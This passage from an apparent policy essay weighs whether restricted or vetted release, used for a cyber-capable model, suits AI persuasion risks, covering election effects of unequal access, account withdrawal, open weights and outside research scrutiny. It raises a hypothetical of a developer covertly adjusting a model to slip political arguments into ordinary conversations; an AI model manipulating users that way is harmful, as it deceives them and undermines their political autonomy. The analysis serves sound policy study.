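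Limiting a model to a short list of users can exclude friendly governments and still fail to keep out every intruder. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reports that European allies had little access to Mythos Preview and that the US government was resisting plans to add 70 more organisations. It also reports that at least one unauthorised group had gained access through one of Anthropic's vendors.

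### Which arguments apply to persuasive text

The argument for restricting release to give defenders time to prepare is much weaker for persuasive text, because no software update can protect readers from a persuasive article. Just Security argues that restricted release suits cyber risks unusually well because the same ability can be used for both attack and defence, and that other dangers may need a different response.

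Defenders could still use a delay to prepare. A government office could start verifying who sends it comments, and a platform could get better at finding networks of fake accounts. But neither step requires early access to a new model, and both could start now, since small open models already write persuasive letters and articles. Propagandists could keep using those models while a better one was held back for two months.

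Delaying release might do more to limit persuasion in conversation, where post-training makes a large difference. It may then be worth restricting something narrower than a general model, such as a version trained to persuade or the labelled conversations needed to train one. The UK AI Security Institute imposed this kind of restriction when it refused to release most of Hackenburg and colleagues' transcripts. This doesn't affect ordinary users, but it makes the experiments harder for other researchers to check.

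Withdrawing access to a model is more useful against chatbot conversations than against generated articles, provided that the company notices the conversations. Closing an account does nothing about articles that an operator has already copied, but it can interrupt a chatbot in the middle of a campaign, because every reply requires the model to run again. The operator can switch to an open model, but this takes some work and may make the chatbot less convincing.

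Limiting a model to vetted users would be much harder to defend when the risk is persuasion than when it is hacking. Anthropic could choose partners who maintain important software, because they have an obvious defensive use for the model. There is no similar group for political persuasion. A company or government that approved users would be deciding which parties, charities and businesses could have the most persuasive tools.

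Unequal access to a model could itself affect an election. In the earlier example, a campaign gained 800 votes with a chatbot that reached 2 per cent of a million voters. A rival that reached as many people with an equally persuasive chatbot would roughly cancel out that gain, but it couldn't do so if only the first campaign had permission to use the model. Open weights reduce this danger by letting both campaigns use the same model, though they also make it available to operators who hide their identity.

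Concentrated power is even more worrying when a company can change a model's answers without telling users. Anthropic's planned methods for limiting AI research included altering prompts and adjusting the model. A company that wanted to slip political arguments into ordinary conversations, as Velez and colleagues did in their experiment, could use the same methods. Nobody has shown that a major developer does this.

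Outside scrutiny also matters here, and open weights have already helped. Because they had open models, Hackenburg and colleagues could train models of different sizes in the same way and separate the effect of size from that of training. With only hosted models, researchers could still measure how persuasive each one was, but they would depend on the developers to find out why.
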